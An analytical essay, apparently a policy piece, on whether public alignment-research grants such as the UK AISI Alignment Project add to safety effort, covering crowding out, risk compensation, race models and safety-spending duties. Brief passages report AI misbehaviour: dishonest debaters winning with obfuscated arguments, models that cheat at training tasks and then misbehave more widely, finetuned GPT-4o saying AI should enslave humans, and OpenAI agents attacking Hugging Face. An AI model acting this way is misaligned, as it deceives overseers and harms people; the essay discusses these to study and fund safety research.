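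Suppose a theoretical result would cost £1 million to find and be worth £600,000 to each of five developers. Together they would gain £3 million, but no developer would pay for the work alone, and each would rather wait for another to do so. If a government paid, society would be £2 million better off.

Some alignment research fits this view well. A proof that a training method stops working once a model surpasses its human supervisors is useful to every company that planned to use the method, but nobody can charge for it after publication. Developers have good reason to pay for other work themselves, because they can more easily keep the benefits. A developer can withhold the data and settings that shaped its own model's character, and a monitor tuned to its own agents is of limited use to a competitor.

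A developer might also prefer not to find certain results. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and advises the Alignment Project, said in a statement for the UK AI Security Institute that he hopes technical research will clarify how severe the risks are. Evidence that alignment is very hard would help governments, but it would be awkward for a company about to release a stronger model. In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, his write-up of a talk by Irving, Edmund Lau counts such evidence as a success because it matters for policy and deployment decisions. Irving and his co-founders write in their launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, that one reason they are staying outside the developers is to be free to say so loudly if they find only obstacles.

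The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the field's main technique, fits the economic argument less well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Irving, established this way of training models on human judgements and published their methods, which competitors then used. But RLHF also made language models much more useful to customers, so the companies had a commercial reason to develop it. Nelson's and Arrow's reasoning applies best to research with no commercial product in view, and it covers only firms. A foundation doesn't need to make a profit, so a shortfall in company spending does not by itself show that a government has to fill it.

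### Methods that fail together

Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before joining AISI, and he used to think most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside developers. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls this "a bad take". He now thinks developers' safety work occupies a "fairly narrow space", because they concentrate on what they are best placed to do, their staff have similar preferences, and there is some groupthink. The *Resolution (fka Sequent)* post adds that a researcher who joins a developer to try something different tends to get drawn into urgent work on current models. Irving was starting a nonprofit when he made these criticisms, so he had an interest in the conclusion, but he has also seen more of these companies from the inside than most of their critics.

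In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Irving described the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as variations on the same mix of methods. Developers train a model to have a good character, use AI systems to help supervise the training of stronger ones (scalable oversight), and monitor the results closely. Anthropic puts more weight on explaining its values to the model, and OpenAI on rules and deference to people. But each plan depends on good behaviour persisting after models become too capable for people to check their work, so all three could fail at once if it doesn't.

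Irving's example of how this can go wrong comes from DeepMind in about 2022. His team had trained a chatbot called Sparrow mainly to answer factual questions, and to avoid racist remarks while doing so. When they then trained it to write poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but also wrote racist poems. Sparrow was weak by current standards, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he thinks developers rely on this too much.

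Debate, one proposed method of scalable oversight, has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Beth Barnes tested it at OpenAI with human debaters and physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could locate the flaw. Irving expects this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, to threaten other oversight methods too, because a model may be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it.

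Trying a different approach can raise the chance that at least one works. Suppose two research programmes each have a 30% chance of producing a method that works. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51%.

Now suppose both programmes rely on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each programme has a 60% chance of success, independently of the other. If it is false, both fail. Each programme still has a 30% chance overall (0.5 × 0.6), but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 42%.

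| Relation between the two programmes | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds | Added by the second programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always succeed or fail together | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| They share one assumption | 30% | 42% | 12 points |
| They are independent | 30% | 51% | 21 points |

An independent programme can therefore be worth funding even if it is less likely to succeed. In this example, an independent programme with a 17% chance of success would add about as much as the one with a 30% chance that shares the assumption. This is probably the best defence of the Alignment Project's long shots, because Irving thinks no single approach is very likely to work.

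Research done outside a developer is not necessarily independent, however. AISI wrote in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it had deliberately chosen areas the AI safety community underrates. But the fund also supports AI control, and OpenAI and Anthropic already use control monitors on their own systems. Outside programmes can share weaknesses with one another. If superintelligence arrives in two to three years, as Irving thinks most likely, every programme that needs five years will be too late. Outside programmes also depend on developers to adopt their results, and Resolution's founders admit that no existing theory nonprofit has changed how deep learning works at frontier scale.

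The example also assumes that one success is enough. Lau doubts this. He expects scalable oversight, for instance, to need help from methods that look inside a model and catch failures that don't show in its answers. If both programmes have to succeed, independence lowers the chance of success from 18% for the pair that share an assumption (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6) to 9% for independent programmes (0.3 × 0.3). Resolution's founders hope for something in between, where partial success in one area fills a gap left by another. The case for variety is still good then, but it depends on both how differently the programmes fail and whether their results fit together.

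### Researchers from other fields

Lau estimates that alignment research so far totals a few thousand person-years, most of them spent on a handful of approaches. He compares the field with cryptography, where a few ideas made secure communication between strangers possible. One was that some mathematical operations are easy to perform but very hard to reverse. A newcomer to a mature field is unlikely to find such an important idea, but the chance may be better in alignment because so few kinds of specialists have worked on it.

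Such a specialist might come from complexity theory. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the project's advisers, helped found the study of interactive proofs in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover, and can detect false claims with high probability without redoing the prover's work. People who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves have a similar problem. The usual theory gives the prover unlimited computing power, but a real AI system may be unable to find the flaw in its opponent's argument. A complexity theorist could look for rules for debate between AI systems under which the honest side wins even when both have limited abilities.

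Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, another adviser, both support the project because it seeks provable guarantees. Lincoln argues that a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure, meaning that training will push a model towards any gap between what its makers reward and what they want. Testing may miss such a gap. A proof would rule it out if its assumptions held for the real system, but they often won't hold exactly. Even Resolution's founders, who are more committed to theory than almost anyone, do not aim to prove such guarantees for neural networks.

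The Alignment Project suggests that economists start with incomplete contracts. A training process cannot specify every behaviour a developer wants, just as an employment contract cannot cover every situation. Economists have studied for decades how to allocate decisions and incentives when a contract has gaps. The project also seeks better ways to predict the behaviour of AI systems that are more capable than today's but still too limited to find the best possible strategy.

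AISI arranged its whole research agenda as questions for particular disciplines, so that specialists can go straight to the relevant part. Lau says this is because scientists like well-posed problems, and many of alignment's core concepts are still fuzzy. AISI also sought out specialists. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving and Srinivas (2025) discussed the project on a forum for users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Irving invited experts in software verification, including people who had never worked on AI safety, to a conference in London. He wanted their help securing the software that AI safety depends on and checking mathematical results about safety.

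A grant has one advantage over a job offer, which is that a professor can accept it without leaving the university. It is less clear how much lasting work grants produce. Some grantees may stay in the field, while others may write one paper and return to their earlier subject.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI's alignment team had concentrated on building the field, while Resolution will put more of its effort into automated research. He expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof. If he is right, a newcomer's skill at proving theorems will become less valuable, although someone will still have to choose which theorems are worth proving. Resolution also plans to hire mainly experienced researchers, and its founders worry that this may reduce opportunities for people early in their careers. Public grants could help those people, but the Alignment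 Project's first round also favoured applicants with a track record.

### OpenAI on the division of labour

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the statement that accompanied its contribution to the Alignment Project, OpenAI concedes that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". Comparative advantage depends on what a developer gives up to do the work. OpenAI's staff might be better at theory than a university group, but if they spend a month on it, they lose a month of experiments that only they could run. The statement therefore assigns work that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power to developers, and conceptual, theoretical and exploratory work to outsiders. OpenAI considers the outside work especially important if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale. Its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, similarly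 called for independent teams that test different assumptions in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

Irving divides the work in nearly the same way. He thinks developers are best at research that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the most capable models. He disagrees about how much of the problem this research covers, because he believes people inside the companies come to see their part as the important part.

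OpenAI's concession is useful evidence because the company runs a large alignment programme itself. But the division also suits OpenAI, because it keeps the most sensitive research inside the company. OpenAI partly created the advantage it claims in that research, since it decides who may examine its models.

Money from developers can also steer outside research towards their own tools. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, and the company had just released two. Credits are valuable for experiments but of little use to a theoretical economist who needs time away from teaching.

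### Developers' own basic research

One objection to this view is that developers already do this kind of work. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind wrote *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with Irving. The paper is a theoretical attempt to solve the problem Barnes had found. Boaz Barak, a complexity theorist from Harvard, was working on alignment at OpenAI that year. Sydney Levine, who studies moral psychology and advises the Alignment Project, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind when the project launched. So developers already hire from some of the fields AISI wanted to reach.

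AI companies also publish fairly basic research. In the 2026 interview, Irving cited work at Anthropic in which models trained on tasks that let them cheat began to misbehave in other ways, and a recent OpenAI paper in which training on good behaviour had wider good effects. These findings concern how training generalises, so they are useful to every developer, including competitors that paid nothing for them.

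Irving answers that the developers are doing hardly any theory. He says that they used to be somewhat dismissive of it and now say they want it, but have not followed through for cultural and historical reasons. That could be true even though developers have a few theorists and have published a few papers. These examples show that some developers will fund such research, but developers may still fund too little of it. If the reason is culture, though, a developer could decide to hire a theory team, and a public grant for the same work would then add less.

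Philanthropy is a bigger problem for this view, because Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution already funds some of the same areas of research as the Alignment Project. Resolution also expects much more money to reach the field through the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic's share sale. AISI announced its awards before the Resolution grant, when large-scale funding for alignment theory was harder to find. The people running a new public programme would have to look harder for neglected work.

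The Alignment Project's fundraising gives mixed evidence for this view. The shortfall that led Irving to appeal for more funders suggests that good research was going without support. OpenAI's contribution shows that at least one other funder was willing to pay when asked, but its reasons for choosing the fund included the existing selection process and pool of vetted projects. Public money may therefore have partly paid for finding good projects, which private funders could then support without repeating the search.

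## The view that public grants replace other spending or speed up development

A sceptic can agree that companies spend too little on alignment research and still doubt that public grants help. Other funders may respond to a grant by cutting their own safety spending. Even if they don't, developers may use the findings to build or release riskier systems sooner, leaving the public no safer.

### The neutrality result

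Published safety research is close to what economists call a public good, because everyone can use it, whoever paid for it. *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) proved that if money moves between people who all contribute to a public good, their total contribution stays the same, even when some of them are much more generous than others. Those who lose £10 give £10 less, and those who gain £10 give £10 more. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) generalised this result and also studied how far government spending crowds out private giving. Neither paper is about AI, so applying them to alignment research is an inference from theory.

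Consider two developers that each have 100 to divide between private use, x, and a shared stock of safety research, S. Private use could be profit, or training a stronger model. Each developer values the outcome at

ln x + ln S

Because of the logarithms, each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A developer keeps giving until one more unit would be worth as much in private use as in the shared stock. With this formula, that happens when x = S. The two private amounts and the shared stock are then equal and add up to 200, so each is 66.7 and each developer gives 33.3.

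Now a government taxes each developer 10 and spends the 20 on safety research. The total is still 200 and the developers still want three equal amounts, so S stays at 66.7. Each developer gives 23.3, exactly 10 less than before, and additionality is 0. Warr's proof is similar. He adds up everyone's budget and finds that total contributions depend on total income but not on who has it.

The developers in this example spend too little. Both would be better off if each gave 50, for a stock of 100, but neither would do so without a binding agreement. This is the free-rider problem that supporters of public grants worry about, and the grant does nothing to fix it.

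If outsiders pay the 20, there is 220 to divide three ways. S rises by 6.7 to 73.3, and each developer gives 26.7. Additionality is 6.7 / 20, or one third. The other 13.3 goes to the developers' private use, so part of the grant indirectly pays for stronger models. With five developers instead of two, the money would be divided six ways, and additionality would be only one sixth. The case where outsiders pay is closer to the Alignment Project, because most British taxpayers give nothing to alignment research.

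Laboratory evidence gives the theory some support. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment on Warr's result in which unexpectedly redistributing income within groups did not change their total giving, although individual participants adjusted less than the theory predicts. Measured responses to real public research spending are a better guide to the size of the effect.

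### When the result fails

Warr's result holds only if everyone who loses money was already giving at least the amount they lose. If the government taxed each developer 40, they would stop giving, and S would rise from 66.7 to 80 because they could not cut their giving below zero.

The same limit applies to a single line of research. A developer that spends nothing on the theory of debate cannot cut its spending on it. If the example also includes a line of theory worth 0.01 per unit to each developer, neither developer pays for it, because one more unit of x or S is worth 1/66.7, or 0.015. If outsiders then spend 20 on theory, neither developer changes its behaviour, and additionality is 1.

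Warr noted that his analysis does not extend directly to two or more public goods. Cornes and Itaya showed in *Models with Two or More Public Goods* (2004) that voluntary funding of many public goods typically produces the wrong mix as well as too little in total. A government that knew which lines of research were neglected could therefore improve the mix even if it had little effect on the total. But a developer that spends nothing on theory today might have planned to start next year. Irving says developers now want more theory, and if they act on that, a grant could displace their future spending.

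Outside research may also be a poor substitute for a developer's own. If developers value each unit of it half as much as a unit of their own work, a grant of 20 affects their decisions as much as a grant of 10 would if they valued both equally. Each developer then gives 30, total spending is 80, and additionality rises from one third to two thirds. But the stock of research, with outside work counted at half its cost, grows by only 3.3 instead of 6.7. Additionality measures spending rather than usefulness, so a grant for research that no developer wants could have an additionality of 1.

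Outside research might also make developers' own work more valuable, which could lead them to spend more. In the UK government's February 2026 announcement, OpenAI's Mia Glaese said that the company's contribution "complements our internal alignment work". This is weak evidence, because a company that planned to cut its own safety team would be unlikely to say so in a press release.

Finally, funders may care about their own giving as well as the total. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) calls this motive "warm glow" and shows that it makes crowding out incomplete. Companies presumably don't feel warm glow, but a company's own research teaches its staff things that a published paper would not, and may help it recruit. If the formula also includes the logarithm of each developer's own contribution, to reflect the value the developer places on it, each developer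 gives 60 at the start and 58.8 after outsiders add 20. Additionality is then 0.88.

| Version of the example | Each developer gives | Total research spending | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 33.3 | 66.7 | – |
| Grant of 20, paid by taxing the developers | 23.3 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Grant of 20, paid by outsiders | 26.7 | 73.3 | 0.33 |
| The same, but outside work is half as useful to developers | 30 | 80 | 0.67 |
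| The same, but for a line that developers don't fund | 33.3 | 86.7 | 1 |
| The same, but developers value their own giving | 58.8 (60 with no grant) | 137.6 (120 with no grant) | 0.88 |

Foundations may fit the neutrality result better than developers do. A foundation that cares only about how much good research happens, and not about who gets the credit, has good reason to withdraw from a project when a government funds it. But it would probably move the money to another safety project, since it still thinks the field is important. Its withdrawal would then not reduce total safety effort, and the grant would change the mix of research more than a count of displaced projects suggests.

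The example also assumes that everyone knows what everyone else will give. Barbieri and Malueg relax a similar assumption and find that crowding out can be less than, equal to or greater than one for one. If it is greater, the grant lowers total spending. AI developers publish no safety budgets, so funders in this field have to guess at one another's plans.

The effect also depends on who acts first. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two simple cases. If a developer sets its safety budget first and outsiders add to it, all the outside work is extra. If the outsiders go first, the developer can see their work and do less. In practice both happen, with delays. A developer is unlikely to cancel a project because AISI has just funded a similar one, but it might decide not to hire for that area the following year.

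### Why safer systems can lead to riskier behaviour

Crowding out reduces how much research a grant adds, and offsetting by developers reduces how much the results of that research lower risk, so the two losses multiply. If a grant has an additionality of one third, and developers' reactions cancel half of the resulting reduction in risk, the grant lowers risk by about a sixth as much as it would without either effect.

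Economists usually call offsetting "risk compensation". *Notes on risk compensation* recounts the classic example, Peltzman's 1975 claim that American drivers had largely compensated for safer cars by driving more dangerously. It also reports especially strong evidence from NASCAR, where going slightly faster can greatly improve a driver's chance of winning.

AI developers are also in a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that its AI would not cause a disaster. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The paper considers three versions, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. In the first version, if capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and each team thinks a rival's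 success would be as bad as a disaster, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

This explains why competitors accept risk, but the model has no variable for safety knowledge. A later model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, does. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

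Performance: p = B · X^β

Safety: s = A · Y^α / p^θ

X is the compute a developer uses for performance, and Y is the compute it uses for safety. A is how much safety a given amount of compute produces, so a breakthrough in alignment research would raise A. The exponent θ (theta) is how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its chance of not causing a disaster is s / (1 + s). The winner gets a prize worth 1 only if neither developer causes a disaster. A disaster can also impose an extra loss on both. Each developer knows all this and chooses its best response to the other.

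Jensen and colleagues use the model to study the price of compute, but their equations also give the effect of a safety breakthrough. Suppose there are two identical developers, and safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute (α = β = ½, θ = B = 1). A published breakthrough then doubles A for both.

| Extra cost of a disaster to each developer | Risk of disaster before | Risk after, if developers did not react | Risk after they react | Share of the gain lost |
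|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 40.4% | 50.2% | About half |
| As large as the prize | 29.6% | 16.7% | 27.5% | 84% |

If a disaster has no extra cost, the developers spend almost the same on safety as before and double their spending on performance. If the extra cost is as large as the prize, they triple their spending on performance and cut safety spending slightly. The parameter values are invented, so these figures are not forecasts. Risk falls in both cases, but the more cautious developers offset more of the reduction by speeding up. They had been holding back because of the danger, so they have more room to speed up when it shrinks.

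Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager and co-authors, in which developers can choose any point on a trade-off between safety and performance. A breakthrough makes systems safer at every level of performance, but competition can erode this benefit completely. However, if a developer has already reached the point where more performance would be prohibitively expensive, it cannot use the breakthrough to raise performance further, so risk always falls. Risk can also rise overall in the model, but Modeling Cooperation calls this highly unlikely in practice because it depends on two restrictive assumptions.

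*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, applies similar reasoning to states. It concludes that if states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will reduce or even reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

Jensen and colleagues found that a government can avoid the problem by subsidising only the most careful developer, if the subsidy is large enough. The developer can then get so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make the race closer and more dangerous. They also found that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety.

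Newer models distinguish when developers race from when they hold back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. This suggests that safety research could, by lowering the risk, restart a race that fear had stopped, although this is an inference from the summary of their result.

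### A single developer with no rivals

Offsetting can happen without a race, as in the one-developer model in *Notes on risk compensation*. Outsiders do an amount of safety work S, and the developer then chooses C, a measure of how capable and widely deployed its AI is. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The outcome is worth 0 to the developer if there is a catastrophe and C + k if there isn't, where k is the value of life without AI.

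The developer's best choice is C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is below k. When k is 0, C always equals S, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1/e, about 37%, no matter how much safety work outsiders do.

If life without AI is better than a catastrophe, as nearly everyone would agree, safety work makes things worse in this model because it makes it worthwhile for the developer to build something dangerous. With k = 10 and S = 10, the developer builds nothing and there is no risk. With S = 20, it chooses C = 10, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 61%. With S = 40, it chooses C = 30, and the chance falls to 47%.

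This extreme result assumes that the developer can always gain by increasing C. If no value of C above 30 were useful or affordable, more safety work would help again, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe would recover to 69% at S = 80 and 93% at S = 400. The essay compares this to aviation. Nobody would fly if aircraft were as unreliable as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flight practical. Later improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight because airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly.

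In the comments, one reader objected that safety concerns were not holding developers back much. If developers are already going as fast as they can, the reader argued, a breakthrough cannot speed them up, and safety research is simply good. The essay's author largely agreed about the present but expected restraint to become more important as systems became more capable and dangerous. That change may have begun, since OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Better safety methods could shorten such pauses.

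The same reader pointed out that much of what people call safety research helps developers agree on how large the risks are. Such agreement could reduce the danger that an unusually optimistic developer goes ahead while the others hold back. Research showing that a popular method is unreliable could have the opposite effect from offsetting, because it gives developers a reason to slow down.

### The government's case for adoption

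The British government presents wider use of AI as a benefit of alignment research. When it launched the Alignment Project, it said that solving alignment "removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption - trust" and would help keep Britain competitive. Nora Ammann of ARIA, which is backing the project, said she expected alignment problems "to define the next decade of AI adoption".

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made a similar argument when OpenAI and Microsoft joined. In the UK government's announcement, he called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and said alignment research tackles it "head-on". The announcement gives faster medical scans, higher productivity and new jobs as examples of the benefits.

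In terms of the single-developer model, the government wants a higher C. This is a reasonable aim if most uses of AI are beneficial and the research makes them safer. A hospital that starts using a reliable model to read scans adds little to the risk of catastrophe. But wider adoption also brings developers more revenue, which they can spend on training more capable models. And if the research increased trust more than safety, people would use AI in situations where it is still unsafe.

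Both announcements also present alignment as a way to keep AI under control, and the July 2025 one mentions national security, so adoption is only part of the government's case. Ministers may emphasise adoption because economic growth is easier to justify to voters and the Treasury than protection from a hypothetical disaster. Still, officials who count adoption as a success have little reason to check for offsetting.

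### Evidence that developers have offset safety gains

The most plausible historical example is RLHF, which trains models on human judgements. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF, by making models more reliable, may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. This is possible, but the essay offers it only as an example and does not measure the effect. Developers also had a commercial reason to release such models.

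To show offsetting, a researcher would need to know what a developer would have released without the safety method. Delays make this harder because, as the essay warns, a safety paper that causes no visible change in a month may still have sped up a later release. Its author asked readers for attempts to estimate risk compensation for existential risks (those that threaten human extinction or something comparably bad) and cited none himself.

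Experiments can test how people behave in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind drove them towards the unsafe option. This supports the assumption that competition increases risk-taking. The experiment didn't test offsetting, which would require giving some participants better safety methods and comparing their choices with the others'.

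Experience in other fields suggests that offsetting is usually partial. *Notes on risk compensation* observes that people who measure the effect of safety improvements usually find some benefit. Modeling Cooperation says the same of seatbelts and bicycle helmets, but thinks competition makes AI different. The main reply to the sceptics is therefore that the world can become safer even if developers take more risks than before, as in both rows of the race example. Even if developers eventually cancel the whole gain, the world is safer until they do.

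A funder concerned about offsetting could choose projects that are less likely to cause it. *Notes on risk compensation* recommends research that makes systems safer if developers were going to deploy them anyway, but doesn't make it much safer to deploy systems they had been holding back. Monitoring for AI agents already in use may meet this condition, at least until developers rely on the monitors to give agents more freedom. Developers have less reason today to fund methods intended only for much more capable systems, so crowding out is less likely, but these methods could later lead a developer to release a system it would otherwise have kept back.

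Some alignment research could also speed up development even if attitudes to risk stayed the same. For example, if the optimiser that Silverstein and Ganguli are testing makes training faster, a developer could adopt it for the speed alone.

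## The view that rules and government research teams achieve more than grants

A grant can add its full value to total safety effort without making any AI system safer. The research has to succeed, a developer has to notice it, and the developer then has to change how it trains or monitors its models. Some critics therefore favor policies that involve developers more directly. A government could require developers to do more safety research themselves, or employ its own researchers to examine their models.

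Small grants can still matter in areas that developers neglect. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, calls £27 million "a rounding error" next to the trillions going into AI development, but much of that spending goes on chips and data centres, while a theorist mainly needs a salary. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), for example, lists no company papers on multi-agent safety, the study of how AI systems behave when many of them interact. Two years later, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A more serious problem for grants than their size is that developers may not use outside results.

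### How outside research reaches developers

Developers say little about how they train their models, so the evidence on this comes from individual cases and is skewed towards results that developers chose to mention.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known success. In standard RLHF, a separate reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and the language model is then trained to score well with it. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University showed mathematically that the separate reward model was unnecessary. DPO trains the language model directly to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while discouraging large changes from the original model. Meta used DPO to train Llama 3 in 2024, and OpenAI later offered it to customers for adapting its models. No rule required either company to adopt DPO, but it made training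 simpler and cheaper, which gave them a commercial reason to use it. Work on such commercially useful methods is also a likely candidate for offsetting.

A result from 2025 had less obvious commercial value. Betley and colleagues, from the nonprofit Truthful AI and several universities, trained GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then misbehaved on unrelated subjects, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the requests in the training data gave a legitimate reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security.

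Anthropic found that a similar idea worked on models that learn to cheat at their training tasks. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but mostly did not develop other kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it had started using this technique, known as inoculation prompting, to train Claude. The technique costs almost nothing because it only changes the wording of some training prompts. Anthropic's own researchers were also working on the problem, so they might have found the technique without outside help.

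Developers can also have good reasons to ignore outside work. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and several universities, published a way to train open-weight models so that later retraining would not easily remove their safeguards. This would have solved a serious problem for companies that release their models' parameters. Within months, Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the attack could defeat the protection. No large developer appears to have adopted the method, probably because it was unreliable. Counting it as an unused result would suggest that developers had neglected useful research, although outside researchers had discovered that the method was unsafe to use.

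The Alignment Project's first grants are too recent for a similar test. If three of its 60 projects eventually change what a developer does, the fund will have paid £9 million for each. That could be excellent value for a method as widely used as DPO, but poor value if a developer was about to invent it anyway.

### A duty to spend on safety

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It does not draft a law to enforce this share, although it supports binding rules in other areas.

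A legal duty would address the free-rider problem directly. In the earlier example, two developers each give 33.3 without a grant, but both would be better off if each gave 50, and a rule could require that. The rule would need no public money, and neither developer would have to worry that its rival would spend less. This fits Zvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. But a rule that requires less than 33.3 would change nothing in the example, because the developers already give more.

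A 1% duty on Anthropic would have the same weakness. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company used at least $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and internal purposes in the first half of 2026. One per cent of that is about £44 million, using the exchange rate of about 75p to the dollar implied by the sterling figures in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). A single developer would therefore match the whole Alignment Project in about 16 weeks. However, if the 6% safety share in Anthropic's sample week was typical, the company would already be devoting six times the required share to safety.

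The table compares this with larger duties. AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, suggests a minimum share of all compute that starts at around 5% and could rise to 25%. The last column is based on the assumption that Anthropic's 6% applies to the full $5.93 billion, which would make its existing safety compute worth about £267 million over the six months.

| Required share | Value over six months | Multiple of £27m | Increase over existing safety compute |
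|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of research compute | £44m | 1.6 | None |
| 5% of all compute | £336m | 12 | £69m |
| 25% of all compute | £1.7bn | 62 | £1.4bn |
| One third of research compute | £1.5bn | 55 | £1.2bn |

Even a modest duty could therefore lead to more safety spending than the grants, but the amount depends heavily on its terms. A duty to spend 5% of all compute on safety would require more than Anthropic seems to spend now, while 5% of research compute would require less. These figures also exclude salaries, which Bengio and colleagues' share of research budgets would include.

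A regulator would first have to define which compute the duty covers. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. If the duty covered only research, a company could reduce it by classifying research compute as compute for serving customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one way the two could become hard to distinguish, in which an outside company uses a developer's model to generate training data and then sends the data back. A duty on all compute would remove the incentive to reclassify work, but it would also increase the cost of serving customers.

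Defining safety research is harder still. Bengio and colleagues include robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in new situations, and methods to reduce bias. Both are worthwhile, but customers already pay for reliability, and a developer could meet much of a broadly defined target without doing any more alignment research.

Companies relabel spending when they have a reason to. Chen, Liu and colleagues studied a Chinese policy that gave large tax cuts to firms whose research spending passed a threshold. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), they estimated that about a quarter of the research spending firms reported was relabeled from other expenses. Relabeling capability research as safety research might be easier, because the same experiment can serve both.

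AI Futures Project proposes that auditors check whether developers publish their work, instead of judging each project's purpose. A developer would publish the code and results from the compute it is required to spend on safety, with limited exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. If it used that compute to make its models more capable, it would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would still need full records to stop companies from hiding useful discoveries among the exceptions.

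A publication requirement would discourage relabelling, but it would also discourage some of the most useful work. A company may not want to test safety methods on its latest production code if it then has to publish that code. Published discoveries could also make every developer's models more capable. AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that using 25% of compute for safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% of compute directly on capabilities.

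The effect of a safety duty also depends on where the developer gets the compute to meet it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that initially gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. If safety's share doubles to 10% at the customers' expense, more capable models still arrive on the same dates. If the 5 points come from capability research instead, its pace falls by only about 5%, because the model assumes that the pace is proportional to the square root of research compute. The delay allows more time for safety research but also prolongs exposure to each generation of risky models.

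In Gan's main scenario, extra safety compute taken from customers and used early cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. These results depend on assumed risks and an assumed effect of safety research, so they are not evidence that a real duty would work this well. The model is more useful for showing what would make a duty go wrong. A fixed share of compute performs almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge of how safety research works, unless the safety work also advances capability, as relabelled capability work would.

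A government could also pay companies to do more. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, proposes a 25% tax credit for American developers that publish their safety research and spend more on it than in the previous year. Anthropic's research and development costs rose about fivefold in a year, and a company growing at that rate could meet the spending requirement while safety's share of its research fell by almost four-fifths. In Haykel's example, a company that spends $40 million can exempt $10 million of income from tax, which would save it $2.1 million at the 21% federal rate, whereas a conventional credit would save it the full $10 million.

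Britain would have trouble imposing a spending duty alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. It could make the duty a condition of selling AI services in Britain, but a developer might give up its British customers rather than redirect billions of pounds of compute. British officials can award a grant without negotiating with developers.

### Research inside government

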